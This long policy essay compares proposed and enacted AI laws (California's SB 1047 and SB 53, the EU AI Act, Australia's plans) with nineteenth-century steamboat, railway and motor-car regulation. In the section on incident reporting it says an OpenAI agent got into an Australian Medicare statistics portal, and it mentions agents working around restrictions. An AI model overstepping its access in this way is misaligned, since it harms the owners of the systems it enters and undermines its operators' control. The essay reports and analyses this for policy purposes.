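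It is less clear how much harm the drift would have done. The most expensive models would still have been covered in 2029, and a threefold rise in the threshold is small if companies are making their largest models many times larger. If the danger comes mainly from the newest and most powerful models, a threshold in dollars tracks it reasonably well. But if a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 is just as dangerous in 2029, the law should still cover it after it becomes cheaper to train. The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, which suggests that its drafters cared about what a model could do rather than how it ranked against other models.

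An earlier draft accounted for improvements in training by also covering any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Legislators removed that clause by the summer of 2024, after technology companies objected. The objection was fair, because a developer would have had to predict a model's abilities to find out whether the law covered it. Removing the clause made the law easier to apply but left it with no way to account for improvements in training.

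### Lindsey's comparison with steamboats and red flags

Lindsey argues that SB 1047 repeated the mistakes of the early steamboat laws and the red flag law. In Lindsey's view, the bill left too much for the agency and a new Board of Frontier Models to fill in later, as Congress did with steamboats in 1838. Lindsey also agrees with critics who objected to the bill's "rigid definitions" and heavy penalties, and compares these to the red flag law. Lindsey recommends rules that are both precise and flexible.

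Both complaints can be right if they are about different parts of the bill. The bill used a fixed number to set what it covered, but its main duty was to take "reasonable care" to avoid an "unreasonable risk", which is about as vague as the 1838 standard of "fit for use". The complaints do conflict over delegation. Lindsey objects that the bill left the agency too much to decide, and also that the agency could not lower the dollar threshold. The second objection is stronger, because the steamboat law of 1852 also delegated a good deal.

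The bill's institutions look more like those of 1852 than those of 1838. It would have required one agency to issue regulations every year, subject to approval by a nine-member board. Lindsey worries that industry would capture the board. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, and no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. That rule was stricter than ASME's for its boiler committee. Finding someone who knows the industry well and has no stake in it would probably have been harder than keeping the board independent.

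The bill's audit rules more closely resemble the 1838 steamboat law. From January 2026 each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor once a year, just as steamboat owners had paid their own inspectors. The agency's binding rules for audits were not due until January 2027, so for a year developers could have chosen whichever auditor took the most lenient view of "reasonable care". The resemblance would have weakened after that, because the agency's rules would have bound every auditor, and the state's Attorney General could have read the full reports and sought penalties from auditors who misled.

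The comparison with the red flag law is weaker. As Lindsey points out, the law of 1865 treated a one-ton car and a fourteen-ton engine alike. SB 1047 had two minimum thresholds to exempt small developers, and the main worry about them was that they would exempt too much. SB 1047 looks more like the Act of 1896, which set a threshold of three tons and left light vehicles almost unrestricted. The note also repeats the story that railway and carriage companies lobbied for the red flag, which the debates do not support. It credits the Act of 1865 with the first numerical speed limits, although Parliament had set limits of ten and five miles an hour in 1861.

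The bill also used an old kind of saving clause, like the one that Sir George Grey obtained in 1865 and that made the traction-engine owner pay in Powell v Fall. Its duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer who complied could still have been sued. The penalties were more modern. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million. This tied the penalty to the size of the project, but the developer of a similar model trained later, when computing was cheaper, would have faced a smaller maximum penalty.

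### Who can change the law now

An earlier version of California's SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the law by regulation, but legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

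Sir Charles Dilke was in the same position in 1883, when he could tell a complaining MP what the locomotive rules were but had no authority to change them. The department is slightly better placed, because it must report publicly each year on whether the numbers still make sense. The steamboat inspectors also made such reports in the 1850s, and complained that Congress ignored them.

SB 53 relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The nearest precedent is the Act of 1873, which made railway companies report how far their signalling fell short of the inspectors' "usual requirements". But the railway companies all reported against the same list, whereas each developer under SB 53 writes its own standard. A developer with a modest framework can therefore comply fully while one with a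 more ambitious framework fails to.

The European arrangement is the most flexible of these. Under the text in force since July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, though its developer may argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power has much the same effect as the clause that California's legislators cut from SB 1047, except that the Commission makes the judgement instead of the developer.

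The Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can raise or lower the threshold, which neither the Home Secretary in 1861 nor the Local Government Board in 1896 could do with their limits. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

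This power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council opposes it. The Motor Car Act of 1903, by contrast, needed a vote each year to remain in force, even if MPs could barely debate it. But the EU loses less if nobody pays attention, because the power being renewed is the power to correct the law.

The Commission will probably need to use this power. If 10^25 operations cost a tenth as much as 10^26, the American projection implies a cost of about $16 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2029. By then many fairly small companies could train a model above the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in operations covers more developers, whereas one set in dollars covers fewer models of any given size. The Act's threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force.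 The French government had a similar power over its boiler formula and took 37 years to abolish the formula, partly because thick plates caused no accidents. A threshold that is too low would cause no accidents either, although it would cost small developers money.

### Reviews without much to review

The Act also sets dates for the European Commission to review it. According to the Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider once a year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also evaluate the Act's broader categories and its AI Office by August 2028, report on the whole Act by August 2029, and assess enforcement by August 2031.

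The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May 2026, was the first yearly review. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans. Many said the same about the list of high-risk uses, and member states generally thought it was too early to amend it. They cited a lack of experience, because the bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could yet enforce them, and the high-risk duties had not started. One member state suggested looking at a ban on AI intended to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing law covered the risk well enough and decided to keep monitoring it.

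The consultation meetings took place in May and June 2025, almost a year before the report was published. The EU adopted the Omnibus, with its two new bans, seven weeks after the report. Lawmakers evidently did not need years of enforcement data to act on a harm that was already obvious.

The Omnibus makes the later reviews harder because it postponed the high-risk duties but left the review dates unchanged. When the August 2028 evaluation is due, the duties for Annex III uses will have applied for eight months, and those for AI in other regulated products will start the same day. In 1906 the Royal Commission on motor cars had two and a half years of experience with the Act it was reporting on.

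The Commission can add a high-risk use by itself if the use falls within one of the eight areas already in the Act and is at least as risky as those on the list. Adding a ninth area or a new ban takes a full amendment. This division is sensible because a ban can end a business, while listing a use only adds to its costs. But it assumes that the eight areas are the right ones, and the British Parliament made a similar assumption about road vehicles in the 1860s.

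### Reporting incidents

In June 2026 an AI agent made by OpenAI got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by using websites. OpenAI told the government about the breach in September, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The company said the breach was unintentional.

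SB 1047 had the clearest deadline of these laws, 72 hours from when the developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had happened. But it might well not have made OpenAI report the breach of a statistics portal sooner. A model acting on its own, without a user's request, counted as an incident only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

SB 53 was already in force in June, but it probably did not cover the breach either, because its definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe. *Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to track and report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. But a serious incident under the Act generally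 means harm to someone's health, rights or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if the breach were covered, the report would go to Californian or EU officials, who would then have to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

British railway law started with much the same gap, since the Act of 1840 covered only accidents that injured people. Parliament closed the gap in 1871, which made sense because a harmless collision can have the same cause as a deadly one. The AI laws mostly still have this gap. An agent that gets past a restriction on a statistics portal may do little damage, but the same behaviour could be much more serious on a hospital's or power company's system.

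Collisions were also much easier to define than AI incidents are. Everyone can agree on whether a train has left the rails. An AI agent may work around thousands of small obstacles in a day, most of them harmless and some of them exactly what its user wanted. A law that required a report of each one would produce more reports than the regulator could handle, so legislators need to set the reporting threshold somewhere between a single workaround and mass casualties.

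Australia may make it mandatory to report AI incidents. In November the government published eighteen recommendations from an official review and accepted them all. The third is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, including of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Misaligned behaviour means an AI system acting against what its developers or users intended, so the rule would cover much more than the Californian or European definitions do. Bot Mutiny's headline presents reporting as already required, which goes further than the recommendation. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

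A reporting deadline for developers would solve only part of the problem, because it starts when the company notices what its agent has done, which may be long after the event. Officials can be slow as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays inside the Australian government after it heard about the breach.

Australia also published the recommendations without the review's findings. The Board of Trade, by contrast, published its inspectors' accident reports for every railway to read. Other developers cannot check their own agents for a fault they haven't been told about, though the Australian government may have good security reasons for keeping some details of the breach private.

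## Arguments for waiting and for acting early, tested against the record

Australia is considering new reporting rules, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead calls for urgent international agreement because AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

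### The case for waiting

Dickinson, a law professor, argues that legislators can't know what a new technology will do, so they should let people use it and leave any harm to the courts. Courts decide real disputes with known facts, and they apply general principles such as reasonable care. Defamation law, for example, already covers false statements that damage a reputation, so nobody needed a law about chatbots when ChatGPT produced a false claim that an Australian mayor had been in prison for bribery.

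The history of steam supports part of this argument, since general duties lasted much longer than numerical requirements. But one of the most durable duties, Prussia's railway liability rule of 1838, came from a statute about a single new technology. This shows that legislatures, like courts, can make rules without specifying engineering details.

Dickinson uses the elevator to show how legislators overreact. New York banned women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and many states barred anyone under 18 from operating one that went faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. But the article's footnotes mention laws requiring automatic doors and safety clutches, which sound sensible. Two court cases, also in the footnotes, suggest why people wanted these laws. In 1880 a New York court rejected a claim from someone who had fallen down an elevator shaft,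 because there was no evidence of how the door came to be open. In 1895 a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against a manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it.

Lawsuits over fires started by railway sparks exposed similar gaps, since English courts did not hold careful companies liable and left farmers to prove carelessness. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that lawsuits bring out facts no legislator could have predicted. That happened in a few spark cases, but the railways often paid quickly to keep fires out of the news. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) predicts the same with AI, because most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations.

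It is also unclear whom an injured person should sue. Eastland quotes a researcher who says the law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. So even relying on liability may require a new statute.

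Dickinson also writes that "legal restrictions should follow innovation, not precede it". American steamboat laws did follow innovation, but they worked poorly while they relied mainly on punishing people after accidents. Explosions fell well below their earlier trend only after 1852, when Congress required pressure tests and licences. Legislators can wait for evidence of harm without leaving the remedy to the courts.

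Dickinson and Frazier think policymakers are far more likely to act too fast than too slowly. Their reason is that statutes are "sticky". Companies build their business around a law and other people make a living from compliance, so a bad law survives. Congress's fixed safety factor for ships' boilers is a good example. But Dickinson and Frazier don't count how often policymakers made each mistake, and people died because Britain was slow to regulate train brakes and factory boilers.

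Dickinson's worry about big companies shaping the rules is justified too. A manufacturer's executive helped turn the American boiler code against a small competitor. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has given US lawmakers its own draft bill. But waiting doesn't remove companies' influence, because they also use it to prevent laws, as Britain's boiler insurers did in 1869 and South Carolina's industrial users did for decades.

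### Howell's red flag argument

Bronwyn Howell has used the red flag law in two articles for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) presents it as a late nineteenth-century rule for cars, although Parliament wrote it for traction engines and dropped the national flag requirement in 1878. *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025) says the law failed in three ways.

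Howell's first complaint is that the law kept people from enjoying faster travel. This is right for the few years before 1896 when usable cars existed.

Howell's second claim is that legislators applied a fear of runaway horses to a machine that was easier to control. The debates of 1865 don't support this. Members worried that engines would frighten horses, which an engine can do even when its driver has full control of it. Howell also says regulators couldn't restrict fast horses, but furious driving was already an offence.

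The third is that people got used to slow cars following a person with a flag, so they didn't know how to avoid fast ones after the repeal, and more of them got hurt. Howell gives no casualty figures. Britain had so few cars before 1896 that hardly anyone can have got used to slow ones.

Howell's general point is better than the example. When a new machine raises a hard question, legislators often answer an easier one about an older machine instead. Parliament did this when it modelled railways on toll roads. Howell thinks legislators are now regulating generative AI as if it were older, more predictable software.

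### The case for acting early

Those who want to act early argue that AI could do harm too quickly, or on too large a scale, for anyone to learn from it. The directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, made this case in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to MPs, and the transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors write that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and point to evidence that this is speeding up development. They believe, though they are "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them.

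This argument can't be tested against the history of steam, because no single steam accident was too big to recover from. Even after the Sultana exploded, Congress could rewrite the law and other boats could follow it, so legislators were able to learn from accidents.

The nearest case is France, which regulated boilers before it had an accident of its own, apparently without seriously damaging its industry. But French officials could learn from boiler explosions abroad, whereas nobody can study another country's experience of AI escaping human control.

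The history is more useful as a guide to acting quickly. Parliament could pass the brake law within weeks of the Armagh collision because the Board of Trade had already prepared its conditions. A government that thinks AI may change quickly could prepare requirements in the same way, even if it isn't ready to impose them.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that other industries did well under strict rules. It cites the drug thalidomide, which caused severe disabilities in more than 10,000 babies before the United States required rigorous trials, and aviation, where the risk of a fatal crash on an American or Canadian passenger's flight fell from 1 in 25,000 in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million now.

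These examples show that an industry can grow under close supervision, but they aren't examples of early regulation. The drug law came after the disaster, and airlines had been flying for decades by 1959. The aviation figures have the same weakness as the boiler figures, because aircraft improved for other reasons while the rules got stricter.

Eguiluz and colleagues make a better argument for early action, which is that AI systems become hard to change once institutions depend on them. British railways are good evidence of this. By 1889 private owners had so many goods wagons that their opposition helped to kill the clauses on safer couplings. Companies that had already fitted inadequate brakes also had good reason to resist replacing them.

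### What governments have chosen

Britain has put international agreement first. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on common safeguards at their November 2027 summit. He has set no timetable for a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. He accepts that governments may have to start on some safeguards before the summit.

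Companies that sell in many countries would benefit from common rules, as British engine owners did from national ones in 1861. But in the United States, state boiler rules came before the common code, and the prospect of different rules in every state gave manufacturers a reason to want one. A country that waits for international agreement before making its own rules gives companies less reason to support common ones.

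Agreement will also be hard to get. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" at the United Nations in September, hours after President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Finland and Norway launched a separate appeal that week for AI to stay under human control. More than twenty countries joined, including Germany and Canada, according to *Burnham* in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad. Wingate (2026) says in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that the appeal also called for mandatory steps before a model's release, and that Britain had not signed it.

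California, New York and Illinois have started with disclosure, passing laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The US administration also wants incident reports, but without a new law. In October its AI task force said that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences. Parliament got much more information from the railways by listing which accidents they had to report.

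### Designs between the two

Dickinson and Frazier accept that legislators will probably pass AI laws anyway. To limit the damage, they suggest sunset (expiry) clauses, sunrise clauses that delay a law until the regulator is ready to enforce it, and retrospective reviews of whether the law worked.

Dickinson and Frazier say a sunset clause forces a law's supporters to produce evidence for it. The Motor Car Act of 1903 had both a sunset clause and a review, but Parliament renewed it each year almost without debate and the government didn't act on the review. Dickinson and Frazier also want the statute to specify in advance which findings will trigger a change, which the 1903 Act did not do.

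A sunrise clause would have helped in France, where the boiler ordinance came long before the instructions for following it. But under such a clause, a company that dislikes the law gains from every delay in preparing for it, especially if the company also helps write the technical standards. A final date for the law to take effect, like the one the European Union has now set for its high-risk rules, limits this risk.

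Another option is to base duties on what a model can do. A bill introduced in Congress in June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a rule could cover a small, specialised model that a training compute threshold would miss. It resembles the steamboat pressure test, which worked on boilers of any design. But testers may fail to find a model's dangerous ability, whereas an inspector can see a weak boiler leak. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

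*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet, according to the paper.

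Brundage and colleagues' plan addresses two problems that also arose in American steamboat inspection. Under the Act of 1838, owners could choose a lenient inspector. The plan calls for rules against shopping for auditors and a body to supervise the auditors, much as supervising inspectors oversaw steamboat inspectors from 1852. It would also make an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the system changes in an important way. The Sultana's certificate stayed valid even after a boiler was patched between annual inspections.

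Audits without legal force can take a long time to change anything. British railway inspectors made good recommendations for decades while railway companies kept using inadequate brakes. Brundage and colleagues hope that government buyers and insurers will push AI companies to act on audits.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to oversee developers that choose to join. These bodies would compete on cost and standards, among other things. Competition might produce better methods, but it could also lead to lenient inspectors like those of 1838.

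### Insurers as inspectors

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that private verifiers have no money at stake, and that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates cars for safety. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, cites Benjamin Franklin's fire insurer, founded in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

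The fullest version of the argument is in Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, so he has an interest in the answer, as Britain's boiler insurers did when they offered themselves as an alternative to the state. But he takes seriously the main objection, that insurance can make people careless because someone else pays for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices prevent more accidents than the cover encourages.

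Trout thinks insurance helps most with rare disasters that hurt people other than the customer. Customers punish a company whose product hurts them, but they may not care about damage to strangers. Railway sparks are a good example, since passengers had little reason to choose a line that burned fewer haystacks. Insurance also helps when a company couldn't pay for the damage it might cause, because otherwise it has too little to lose.

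Boiler insurers could be good inspectors, but some neglected inspections when a policy put little of their money at risk. Trout says moral hazard depends mainly on how much a policy covers. An AI insurance policy large enough to make the insurer careful would therefore also give the developer less reason to be careful, unless the developer had to bear part of the loss.

AI insurers would also have far less experience to work with. The Manchester association looked after about 1,600 boilers for eight years, or about 12,800 boiler-years, and had three explosions. An insurer covering five leading AI developers would need about 2,560 years to build up as many company-years. It would see small failures much more often, but these may not help it much in estimating the chance of a disaster.

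The market may not provide this cover by itself. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI, while Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says start-ups and specialists are filling some of the gaps. American insurers similarly stopped covering steamboat explosions when the country most needed good inspectors.

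Trout therefore wants the law to require insurance, but only against catastrophes. Ideally, a single insurer owned by the developers (a mutual) would provide it, and a developer could not meet the requirement by insuring with its own subsidiary. One insurer for the whole industry wouldn't have to cut prices or relax its conditions to keep customers, a protection from rivals that the Manchester association lacked. Compulsory insurance would also reach careless companies, which boiler insurers could only turn away. The weakness is that the developers would own the insurer that inspects them.

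Very large losses could still bankrupt a mutual. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes combining compulsory insurance with an industry fund for smaller, recurring losses and government backing for the largest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which developers would share liability for one another's disasters, giving each a reason to watch the others. These schemes would pay for damage that money can repair, but they would not help much with the loss of control that Burnham fears.

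### How far AI resembles steam

Steam accidents were local and frequent, and people could count them and learn from them, though this took a long time and many deaths. AI also produces many small incidents, and people could learn from reports of those in much the same way. But if the worst AI accident could be very large and come without smaller ones first, waiting to learn from it is a bad plan. That possibility favours acting early, though only against the most extreme risks.

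Early supervision also suits AI because only a few companies train the most capable models, and a regulator can easily find them, whereas nobody had counted Britain's boilers by 1870. But those companies are rich and well informed, which makes regulatory capture more likely, and other developers will soon catch up. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been four to seven months earlier. A rule that covers only the leading developers may therefore hold back a dangerous ability for less than a year.

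A weak plate endangered the people near one boiler, while a fault in an AI model is present in every copy, which strengthens the case for acting early. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for all users at once, whereas American railways needed years to fit new couplers. This weakens the argument that regulators must act before the technology spreads, except for open models, whose developers can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

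Boilers changed over decades, so a fixed number in a rule could stay roughly right for years. AI changes in months, which makes detailed technical rules much riskier and supports Dickinson's preference for general duties. This pace also weakens the advice to wait until the technology settles, since that may not happen for a long time. Unlike steam engines, AI can also help design its successors.

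AI also has many more uses than any single machine the early laws covered, although steam was fairly general too. The same kind of boiler could drive a mill or a boat, and governments mostly regulated the uses separately. That approach suits AI in hiring or medicine, but it suits a model's general abilities less well because they may be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for them.

Finally, the laws that people remember are a biased sample. The red flag and Dickinson's elevator laws are memorable because they are funny. Hardly anyone mentions the water-pressure test, and the passengers it saved can't be identified. Supporters of regulation are biased too, because they remember disasters that led to good laws and forget scares that came to nothing.

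Boilers, railways and cars are a biased sample too, because all three succeeded. If a law had stopped a promising machine in its first years, few people today would know about the loss. The steam carriage of the 1830s may be the nearest example, though weak boilers and competition from the railways probably mattered more than the tolls.
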